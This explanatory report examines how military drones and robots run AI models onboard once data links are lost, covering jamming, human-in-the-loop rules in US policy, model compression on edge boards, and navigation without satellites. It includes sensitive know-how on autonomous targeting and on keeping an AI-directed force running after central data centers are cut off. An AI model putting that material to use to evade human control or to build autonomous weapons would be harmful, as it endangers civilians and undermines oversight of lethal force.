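# Onboard AI autonomy in drones and robots operating without data links

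## Which connections a drone can lose, and what each one does

Most military drones (uncrewed aircraft) depend on something outside the aircraft, such as a pilot with a radio, a satellite or sometimes a server. Engineers have begun to move part of that work into the aircraft by giving it an onboard model, which is an AI model that the machine's own computer stores and runs. A data link is any connection by radio, satellite or cable that carries commands, video or data. A drone or ground robot with a suitable onboard model can hold a course, recognise a vehicle or finish an attack after losing its data link. Most of the field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where such machines were still rare in 2024. That year Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI functions, or one for every two hundred built, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current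 Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The share has very likely grown since.

Commanders need their soldiers to cooperate. A small group that used AI to direct armed force would need fewer people, but it might need large computers, which are mostly in central data centers, the big fixed sites that train AI models or run them for many distant users. Cutting off the data centers might then stop the force, unless the machines in the field already carried what they needed. The question is whether the force could keep operating after losing the data centers, and for how long.

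### One flight and its outside supports

An ordinary attack in Ukraine uses an FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by hand while watching its camera feed through goggles. It is often a one-way weapon. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a team that flew them in the Donbas region. Typically, another drone has already found the target. As the FPV drone flies out and descends toward it, the pilot's picture may break up. Enemy jamming can cause this. So can a big tree between the drone and the pilot, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, which summarises Jajcay's account.

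Drones may use a pilot's radio link, satellite navigation, shared battlefield data and remote computing. Of these, a simple FPV drone needs only the radio link to fly.

The pilot's link carries commands up to the drone and video back down. Jamming adds noise to the link's frequencies, and a receiver can pick out a signal only while it is strong enough compared with everything else on those frequencies. As a drone approaches a target with a jammer beside it, the jamming gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker, so the link tends to fail just when steering matters most. Terrain has much the same effect, because the frequencies that carry video travel roughly in straight lines and a diving drone drops behind trees, buildings and hills.

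Some links hold up better than others. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone with more than 500 systems deployed in Ukraine, scans for interference and changes frequency, according to CSIS. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that nobody can jam electronically, although Responsible Statecraft points out that the connection to the operator remains the weak point. Over longer distances the link may run through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London explained in Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that Starlink antennas help the operators of sea drones guide the craft and view video to classify targets. As that headline indicates, a link of this kind can also be lost without radio interference, because its owner can switch it off.

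A plain FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot crashes or drifts away. To finish the attack, it needs terminal guidance, which steers it toward an already chosen target during the last part of the flight. If the pilot had not yet chosen a target, the drone would also need target recognition, which is software that detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as, for example, vehicles or people. Adding target recognition is a much larger technical and legal step than adding terminal guidance.

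Satellite navigation supplies position and precise time. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. Jamming usually leaves the receiver with no position, but the drone's software can detect the loss and switch to another method of navigation. Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one, so the receiver gives a wrong position that looks normal and the drone may fly to the wrong place.

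An FPV pilot who steers by landmarks can fly without satellite navigation, but a drone flying several hundred kilometres needs a substitute. It can use visual odometry, which estimates the drone's movement from changes between camera images, or map matching, which finds its position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Russia already uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites and keep homing on a target after losing contact with the operator, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026.

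Crews use shared battlefield data to decide where to send a drone. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, puts enemy positions from many sensors on one digital map. A drone that can no longer receive updates has only what its crew loaded before launch. That may be enough to hit a fuel depot, but a column of vehicles will have moved. Molfar Intelligence Institute treats this as the main reason for Russia's interest in full autonomy. In its account, a long-range weapon without a satellite network or a chain of relays can reach only targets in the rear whose coordinates the attacker already knows, unless it can search an area and pick out a target by itself.

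### Training, inference and the distant computer

Remote computing is the support most directly tied to data centers, and it covers two activities, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, from data. Training a recognition model means running many labelled pictures through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until its answers match the labels. Inference is running the finished model on a new picture. Training takes place before the flight, usually on powerful computers. Inference takes place during the flight, and if the model is on board, it needs no contact with the computers used for training, so a drone already in the air would fly the same if those computers lost power.

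Inference can also run on a remote server, which receives the drone's video, runs a larger model than the aircraft could carry and returns the result. Real-time recognition takes a lot of computation because it means analysing 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels, according to CSIS. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence analyses reconnaissance video on a central platform and saves some of its most demanding processing for low-resolution or high-altitude footage, which people find hardest to interpret. Remote inference suits attack drones poorly because they would have to send the video over the link that the enemy is trying to jam. Ukrainian companies have instead trained small models on small datasets, so that cheap chips on the drone can run them.

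The ministry lets approved developers train models on selected parts of its large military dataset, inside a protected environment that it controls. A drone can therefore fly without the ministry's computers but still depend on them for its next software version.

Jamming at the front does not affect a distant server, but remote computing fails when someone destroys the site, when its power or cables fail, when its software breaks, or when its owner withdraws the service. The nearest thing to a test in Ukraine came on the night of 24 July 2025, when Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs its core network, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms*, so neither jamming nor an attack was involved.

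Accounts of the damage differ. Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews. He called reliance on cloud services (computing rented in distant data centers) a "huge risk" and said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". But Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Polskie Radio reported that another drone commander postponed several missions. Dmitriev's claim looks too strong for that night, since some units went on fighting. However, the outage was short and disabled a communications network while leaving the data centers behind it intact, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if those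 data centers were lost for weeks.

### Who chooses the target

Losing a link can also remove a person from the decision to attack. Writers on these weapons usually distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets while a person watches and can intervene only to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack after launch.

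All this depends on a working connection. If a weapon keeps attacking after its supervisor can no longer reach it, the human is out of the loop for the rest of that flight, however the weapon was classified at launch. Its designers can prevent this only by making it break off its attack when the link fails, which gives up much of the military advantage of autonomy.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quoted this wording when it took effect. The definition includes weapons that can work this way even if an operator can override them. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch's *Review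 of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out that the new version dropped the word "human".

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes some "fire and forget" missiles in this class because a person identifies the target before the missile guides itself there. The primer equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones with a human out of the loop.

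Whether a drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how well the drone flies after losing its signal. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight after losing the pilot's signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* contrasts that attack with the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. The V2U would meet the definition if the description is accurate, but the description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and an opponent's claim about a weapon is weaker evidence than an observed attack.

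The definition is unclear about what counts as "specific groups of targets." A Just Security article gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator could decide this over a link, but without one the answer has to be in the software before launch, and it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers what the software then selects.

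Policy can also keep a weapon from doing everything it is technically able to do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as capable of a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior approval, with some exceptions, for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone with no data link can only end the attack. The 2012 directive, since superseded, explicitly prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets on their own if they lost communications.

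None of this is a ban or requires a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 version of the directive. The 2023 version asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains can mean judgment about when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nonetheless quoted a Defense Department official in June 2026 as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

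The directive's text may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 definition is the latest available.

### Jamming and data centers are different tests

When a drone flies through jamming and hits its target, this shows only that it didn't need the operator's radio link for that part of the flight. It still depends on people, servers and factories that jamming doesn't affect. A factory built it from parts that other factories supplied, and a crew charged it, armed it and carried it to the launch point. People collected the pictures used to train its recognition model and will have to collect more. CSIS found that such models require a steady supply of fresh battlefield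 data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

Ukraine's experience can also mislead about how losing data centers would affect a more automated force. Most of Ukraine's drones never used a data center in flight. A person flew them over a data link, and the guidance and recognition modules that CSIS describes run on the drone itself. An attack on data centers would have had little effect on those flights, because human pilots were making the decisions that a more automated force might hand to a large remote model. A force that had replaced its pilots and planners with such a model could be left without direction within minutes of losing the connection.

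Even a force whose machines carried their own models would lose capability over time, with some resources lasting longer than others. Small drones' batteries last minutes. Target locations may be out of date within the hour, while a recognition model might stay useful until the enemy changes how its vehicles look. Stocks of drones and ammunition could last days or months, depending on how much the force had stored and how fast it used them.

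## Fitting AI models onto a drone's computer

A drone can run a model that its own computer could not have trained. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores the corrections it is calculating as well as the parameter itself. A model with eight billion parameters therefore takes up 128 GB before any training data is loaded, and the computers repeat the calculation over trillions of words. The trained model is a file of numbers that anyone can copy. Running it, which is called inference, takes much less memory and calculation than training, but is still difficult on a machine weighing a few kilograms, so engineers usually shrink the model first.

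### Memory limits both size and speed

A model's size in memory is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Eight billion parameters take 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits. A trillion parameters take 500 GB even at 4 bits.

Memory also limits speed. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the computer normally has to read every parameter from memory. The model's top speed is therefore the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second) divided by the size of the model. With 100 GB/s of bandwidth and a 4 GB model, the top speed is 25 tokens a second. A faster processor can't raise it, because the processor would spend longer waiting for the memory.

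In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published speeds that can be compared with this arithmetic. They ran three sizes of vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, on an 80-gram drone computer. The computer was one of Nvidia's Jetson boards for robots, with a memory bandwidth of about 100 GB/s.

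| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Ceiling at 4 bits and 100 GB/s | Speed that Wu and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 100 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 50 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 29 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens/s | not tested |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 0.2 tokens/s | not tested |

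At every size the real speed was about a third of the ceiling, which ignores calculation time and software delays. Before the team optimised its software, the 7-billion-parameter model took a full second per token on the same board, nine times as long. Results from different teams vary even more, so a single published speed is weak evidence of what a board can do. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) recorded about 0.3 tokens a second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, got 8 tokens a second from a 4-bit model of the same size on the same kind of board.

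Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid the bandwidth limit because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 30 billion at a time, the computer would read 15 GB per token and could in principle reach six or seven tokens a second. But it would still need 500 GB of memory, because the next token may need different parameters. These models can also use more energy than their number of active parameters would suggest. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) tested a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token. On a Jetson limited to 15 watts, the model used about twice as much energy per token as an ordinary one-billion-parameter model.

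Boards with more memory can hold larger models. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on a Jetson with 64 GB of memory. A 32-billion-parameter model would fill that memory at 16 bits, so it has to be stored at lower precision. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) used a Jetson with less memory, where the limit was 7 billion parameters for 16-bit models and 14 billion for compressed ones.

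### What compression costs

The usual way to shrink a model is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Suppose a group of parameters all lie between −0.75 and 0.75. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the computer divides the range into 15 steps of 0.1 and rounds each parameter to the nearest value. A parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.25. With 8 bits there are 255 steps, so the rounding error is much smaller. The computer also has to store the step size for each group, so a "4-bit" model uses slightly more than 4 bits per parameter.

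Quantizing a language model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, tested ten ways of quantizing language models and found that the 8-bit versions mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original's accuracy. At 4 bits, the results depended on the model and the method. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 71.7% on a broad multiple-choice test at full precision and between 69.9% and 71.2% at 4 bits. The smaller Phi 3.5 Mini dropped from 68.1% to between 60.3% and 65.9%. On a programming test that requires writing a whole working function, Phi dropped from 52% to between 17% and 45%, while Qwen hardly changed. Basta suggests that larger models tolerate rounding better because they have more redundant parameters, which would mean that quantization reduces accuracy most in the small models that fit most easily on a drone.

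Other studies found similar average losses, with some much larger exceptions. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), the typical loss was 1–4%, but one 4-bit model lost 14% on one test and one 8-bit model lost 17% on another. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on questions about patient records. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1% and its peak memory use from 148 GB to 54 GB. The 8-bit version scored only 65.1%. More bits should mean less rounding error, so the quantization method probably caused the drop. The number of bits alone doesn't predict the loss, so a developer would have to test the compressed model on its actual task.

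For a fixed amount of memory, a model with more parameters at 4 bits is generally better than one with fewer at 8. Four gigabytes can hold eight billion parameters at 4 bits or four billion at 8 bits. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4 bits gave the best accuracy for a given memory budget, and that below 4 bits the model's behaviour generally changed too much for extra parameters to compensate. The tests all used text, so they are only a rough guide to how well a compressed model would recognise a vehicle from the air.

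Pruning removes parameters, or whole sections of the model, that contribute little to its output. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, using the large model's answers and often the probabilities it gave to the alternatives, which carry more information than a correct answer alone. A distilled model runs no faster than any other model of its size, but it may be more capable. There is little evidence on how much either method reduces a drone's performance. Wu and colleagues list both among the common techniques but measured neither, and the quantization studies above don't isolate their effects.

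Wu and colleagues measured the effect of pruning the input. Their system discards three-quarters of each picture, keeping the pieces most relevant to the drone's instructions, so it spends little time processing sky or blank walls. The drone still completed about 92% of its navigation tasks in simulation. When the system discarded pieces without regard to the instructions, performance fell as it discarded more.

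### Weight, power, heat and delay

Weight is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does its map matching with a unit weighing about 20 kg, with a 1980s-design processor, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute. Newer Russian drones do a similar job with a computer the size of a credit card.

Power use is also manageable in flight. Liao and colleagues measured 13.5 watts for an entire Jetson board while a 2-billion-parameter model answered questions about pictures. A 20-minute flight at that rate would use 4.5 watt-hours. A small quadcopter's motors draw at least a hundred watts to keep it in the air, so the computer shortens the flight only slightly. Its power use would matter more on a robot that waited on the ground for hours with its camera running.

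How hot a drone's computer gets depends on the chip and the cooling. When Liao and colleagues ran the model on a Raspberry Pi's main processor, the chip reached about 85 °C. After 14 to 17 minutes it slowed down to avoid damage, and output fell by about 24%. When a separate AI chip ran the model, the board stayed at around 55 °C and kept its speed for the full half hour. Both tests were done in a 20 °C room with a fan. A sealed case in the sun would be harder to cool, although many one-way flights would end before overheating mattered.

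Delay is a more serious problem, because the drone keeps moving while the model runs. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers less than a metre between two frames of ordinary video. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) found that a model with only 256 million parameters took 2.76 seconds on a Jetson to answer a question about a picture. A drone at that speed would travel 55 metres in that time. About half of the delay came from processing the picture, which the bandwidth ceiling doesn't include. The same model took 0.72 seconds on a server, not counting the time to send the picture there.

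A model that is too large for a drone's computer runs much more slowly. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), an unquantized 11-billion-parameter model took an average of 31 seconds per query on hardware meant to represent a drone's computer. At 16 bits each, its parameters alone would need 22 GB of memory. The drone, which was flying indoors, drifted out of its safety zone while it waited for directions.

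Designers get around the delay by dividing the work. Wu and colleagues cut the time between receiving an image and making a decision from about 4.1 seconds to half a second, which is still too slow for steering around obstacles. They left steering to conventional flight software, which updates more than 200 times a second and uses the model only to decide where to go. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a 256-million-parameter model two modes, a fast one that outputs short guidance commands and a slower one that describes the scene and its hazards.

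### What small image models can do

Most of the AI on today's military drones is much smaller than any language model. A small image detector, used for target recognition, may have around ten million parameters, which take up 10 MB at 8 bits each. Reading them once per frame at 30 frames a second uses 0.3 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a tiny part of what the Jetson has. The detector processes each frame in a single pass and generates no text, so it can keep up with video on a cheap chip.

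Russian weapons use simple boards of the Raspberry Pi 4 class for camera navigation and terminal guidance, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute. Target recognition can run on the more expensive Jetson Orin. Ukrainian investigators found one in the wreckage of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026. They said the drone had no radio antenna and that they could read the code listing which objects it should attack, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish startup whose attack drones choose targets with a small onboard model and no outside communication.

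Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets partly because such models can run on cheap chips, according to CSIS. A company can also retrain a small model quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage, using pictures from its own missions or from social media. Small models can be more accurate at a narrow job, too. The defence ministry's team found that specialised models, each trained for one type of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than a comprehensive model. Drone makers that train on the ministry's data can request footage that matches their aircraft's camera and usual altitude.

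Hardware cost matters because a one-way drone's computer is destroyed with the drone. One Ukrainian company's guidance module, including the camera, cost around $50 to $100. CSIS relied mainly on interviews with developers and officials, and its evidence ends in December 2024, so it documents the preference for small models better than the claimed gain in accuracy.

A specialised model can also lose much of its value quickly. The ministry's team trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns moving through northern Ukraine. When the Russians withdrew from the north in 2022, most of that traffic stopped and the models became much less useful. The team then had to start analysing drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

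### What models with a few billion parameters can do

A vision-language model can follow instructions without a fixed list of object classes. Wu and colleagues gave their drones written instructions, such as one to fly to a particular door, search nearby for a yellow pillow and then hover in front of a refrigerator. The drones completed 91 of 101 real-world tests with all the computing on board. They also completed 17 of 20 tests in dim light and 17 of 20 in which a person stepped into their path. Most failures occurred because the drones misjudged where the target was. They had trouble finding the fifth tree in a row, for instance, and could not reliably recognise a spoon because it was too small.

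Without special training, models of this size are less dependable. Liao and colleagues tested a general-purpose 2-billion-parameter model on 25 questions about photographs, charts and documents, and it answered 60–64% correctly. A similar model given written descriptions instead of pictures scored 76–80%, so some of the errors probably came from misreading the pictures. Shrinking the pictures to save energy cut accuracy to below 50%. This would be a problem for a drone, since a distant vehicle may already take up only a few pixels.

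Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, don't fit on a small drone. Their developers mostly keep the number of parameters secret, but the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a trillion or more. Wu and colleagues had small and frontier general-purpose models choose where a simulated drone should fly. On one set of outdoor tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model with no training in aerial navigation succeeded 15% of the time, ChatGPT 5.2 21% and Gemini 3 Pro 32%. The team's own small model, which was trained for aerial navigation but not on those tasks, succeeded 78% of the time.

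So a small model trained for a task can easily beat a much larger one that wasn't. This doesn't show that small models have caught up in general. Neither large model in the comparison had been trained for flying, and the better one succeeded about twice as often as the small one without such training. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since then.

### Why planning suffers more than perception

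A model's small size most hurts open-ended planning, which means deciding what to do in a situation the model wasn't prepared for. One reason is that errors build up over successive steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step plan about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step it does so only about 60% of the time. A wrong step early in a plan can ruin everything after it, whereas a detector that misses a vehicle in one frame usually gets another chance in the next.

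Planning also requires more output. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 9 tokens a second on the 80-gram board, and at that speed, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a decision would take almost two minutes. Designers can shorten the reasoning, but models often need those intermediate steps to solve hard problems.

The flight experiments fit this explanation. Before its special training, the drone model used by Wu and colleagues scored 77% on understanding a scene but only 18% on tasks with three or more steps. Training raised those scores to 86% and 88%. Part of the improvement depended on a helper program that splits an instruction into steps and keeps track of what the drone has already seen. Without it, the trained model's success rate fell from 88% to 57% on multi-step tasks and from 98% to 96% on flying to a single object.

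These results also show that small models can learn to plan for kinds of task that their developers anticipated. However, a multi-step task in these tests was something like visiting a chair, then a pillar, and then landing on a carpet. Success at such tasks is little evidence that a model could decide which of several towns to defend with the remaining drones, which is a much harder and less predictable problem. A force whose machines had only small models could probably still carry out missions that people or larger models had already planned, but it would be much worse at replacing those plans when the situation changed.

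The force wouldn't necessarily need a data center to regain that ability. Five hundred gigabytes is far too much for a small drone, but a single server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB of memory and could fit in a building or a large vehicle with a power supply of several kilowatts. The force could install an open-weight model on it in advance, and such models trail the best closed ones by only some months. The drones would then depend on a data link to that server for new plans, and the enemy could jam the link or destroy the server.

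## Navigating without satellite signals

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can still estimate its position. It starts from its last known position and adds up its movements since then, using motion sensors and usually a camera. Errors in the measurements add up too, so the estimate drifts away from the true position. To remove the drift, the drone has to compare something it can measure, such as a picture of the ground, with a stored map. All of this can run on the drone's own computer. (Engineers call GPS and similar satellite systems GNSS and call drones UAVs, so both abbreviations turn up in the titles of their papers.)

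### Inertial sensors

An inertial sensor combines accelerometers, which measure acceleration, with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Software adds up the acceleration to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get position. The sensor needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it.

A drone or robot can estimate its position by adding up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adding up velocity to get position, but errors grow quickly. If the acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount b, the velocity is wrong by bt after t seconds and the position by ½bt². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1,800 m after ten.

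Gyroscope errors can be worse over long periods. Accelerometers register gravity as well as movement, so the software subtracts gravity using an estimate of which way is down, calculated largely from the gyroscope readings. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees in that estimate leaves about 0.01 m/s² of gravity in the calculation. If the gyroscope drifts at a steady rate ω, the tilt error keeps growing and the position error after t seconds is gωt³/6, where g is gravity and ω is in radians per second. A drift of one degree per hour gives a position error of less than 2 m after one minute but about 1,700 m after ten.

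Better inertial sensors only delay drift. *Towards Offline Navigation for Small UAVs Using Lightweight CNNs and Satellite Maps* (Kempf, Umansky and Kochersberger, 2026) reports that even the best inertial systems drift, though they can cost up to 100,000 times as much as the cheapest. Few buyers would put an expensive system in a drone that flies once.

Other instruments can slow the drift more cheaply. *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro et al., 2026) describes a system that adds air-pressure sensors and a compass, and reports an error of about 4% of the distance flown without a camera. Measuring airspeed limits the velocity error, so the position error grows roughly in proportion to distance. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 12 km in ten minutes and would be about 480 m off. The team works for the Spanish company that makes the system, so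 it has an interest in good results.

### Visual odometry

Visual odometry measures a drone's movement relative to the ground. The software picks out distinctive points in one camera image, such as the corner of a roof, and finds them again in the next. It uses the shift in their positions to calculate how the camera has moved and turned. Each result is a small step, perhaps 0.8 m forward and half a degree to the left, and the drone adds the steps together.

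A single camera can't distinguish a short movement near the ground from a long one high above it, because both can shift the picture by the same amount. So the software also needs the drone's height or its acceleration. If the height it uses is 2% too large, every distance it calculates from that height will also be 2% too large.

The resulting error grows with distance. Train García and colleagues report an error of about 1% of the distance flown for their camera system, which would put a drone 500 m off after 50 km. A constant heading error of one degree would alone put the drone about 870 m to one side over the same distance.

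Height makes visual odometry harder. When a drone flying at 100 m moves forward one metre, the ground directly below appears to shift by 0.57 degrees. At 1,000 m it shifts by only 0.057 degrees, and a tiny tilt of the camera can look the same as forward movement. *ROVO* (2026) proposes using the camera to measure only rotation on such flights, since turning still moves distant scenery across the picture. According to CSIS, the American drone maker Skydio at first limited its camera navigation to 30 m because there were too few visual features at greater heights, and later extended it to 300 m.

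Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj (2026), in *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage*, tested five camera navigation systems on downward-looking aerial video. On short flights at 110–120 m, the best system had an average error of 0.53% of the route. Errors were much larger on rural helicopter routes of 28.5 and 37.4 km, where even the best systems were off by an average of 1.3 and 2.7 km respectively, and the team considered none of the tracks usable. Most of the systems can correct themselves when they return to a place they have already recorded, which doesn't happen on a one-way flight.

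The test was generous because the team shifted, rotated and rescaled each estimated track to fit the true one before measuring the error, which a drone in flight can't do. But it was also harder than a real flight because the systems had neither an inertial sensor nor an altimeter. A figure of 1% is therefore reasonable for a well-equipped drone over easy ground, but it would be rash to assume it for every 50 km flight.

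### How map fixes limit the error

Map matching finds a drone's position directly. The software searches the part of a stored map around the drone's estimated position for the place that best matches the camera image. The resulting position is called a fix, and its error depends on the quality of the match and the map, not on how far the drone has flown.

Suppose visual odometry drifts by 1% of the distance flown and the drone gets a position fix, accurate to 30 m, every 5 km. The error grows by up to 50 m between fixes, so it reaches at most 80 m before the next fix brings it back to 30 m, however far the drone flies. Without fixes, the error after 200 km would be 2,000 m.

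Regular fixes also make the next one easier to find. If the drone's position is uncertain by 1,000 m rather than 50 m, the software has to search an area of the map 400 times as large. The search takes longer, and the area contains more places that look alike.

A drone usually combines each new fix with its existing position estimate, most often using a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more certain of the two. If the odometry is uncertain by 40 m and the fix by 10 m, the fix gets 94% of the weight and the combined position is uncertain by 9.7 m. The software can also reject a fix that lies implausibly far from the expected position, as Deng and Sentis (2026) did in *AeroMap3D*. This protects against false matches, but if the drone has drifted further than the software allows for, the software may reject correct fixes too. Kempf and colleagues point out that a wrong fix will pass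 the check if it happens to agree with a wrong estimate.

### From cruise missiles to cheap boards

Navigation by stored map dates from the 1950s, when the US Air Force's Mace cruise missile used a system called ATRAN. ATRAN compared radar returns from the ground with stored radar maps. It was hard to jam, but the missile could fly only where the Air Force had radar maps.

Later missiles used terrain contour matching (TERCOM), which estimates the missile's position from the height of the ground below it. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and subtracting that from its altitude above sea level gives the ground's height. Repeated measurements produce a profile, for example 120, 135, 160 and 140 m. The computer searches a stored elevation map for a line with the same sequence of heights. TERCOM works poorly over flat land because the heights are nearly the same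 everywhere.

Digital scene matching (DSMAC) instead reduces the camera's image to black and white and finds where it best fits a stored black-and-white image. This suits flat ground with visible structures such as roads and buildings. Missiles typically used TERCOM on the way and DSMAC near the target. Kempf and colleagues estimate that TERCOM is accurate to about 60 m and DSMAC to 20 m or better, 95% of the time. They treat both figures as rough, because reliable specifications aren't public.

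The American Tomahawk missile carried the DSMAC scene-matching system in the 1980s, and Russia's Kh-101 uses the same principle. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute, the Kh-101's 20 kg unit has an Intel 386 processor running at about 25 MHz and 32 MB of flash memory. The small boards that now do this job in Russian drones run at 1.5–1.8 GHz, at least 60 times the clock speed, and have 4–8 GB of memory. Molfar names the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones among the weapons that use these boards.

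The difference in weight is somewhat exaggerated, because a bare board has no camera, power supply or protective housing, and the 20 kg unit also handles data from the missile's other navigation systems. The comparison does not show how accurate the new drones are, but it does explain why map matching has spread from expensive missiles to drones that a country can build in large numbers. Now that the computer is no longer the obstacle, the camera's view and the quality of the map matter more.

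### Flight tests

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone in a competition run by SPRIN-D, a German government innovation agency. The drones had to follow waypoints on an airbase in Bavaria, below 25 m and without satellite navigation. The winner used a laser scanner to measure the heights of nearby trees and buildings and matched them with a stored height map. Flights of more than a kilometre ended because of flat batteries or technical faults, not because the drone lost track of its position.

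The overall result is less impressive, since only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 m. Some teams tried to match camera pictures with satellite images, but this proved highly unreliable so close to the ground, where the camera captures walls and the sides of trees that don't appear in satellite ones. During the competition, Werner and colleagues had to reconstruct the drone's true path by hand, to within about 5 m, so small differences in their results mean little.

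Satellite-image matching works better at higher altitudes. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) combined it with visual odometry on five flights at 60–150 m, running the matching about 2.6 times a second on a Jetson board. Adding the matching reduced the average error from 10.4 m with odometry alone to 2.9 m. About 13% of matches failed, and the drone then relied on odometry until the next one succeeded.

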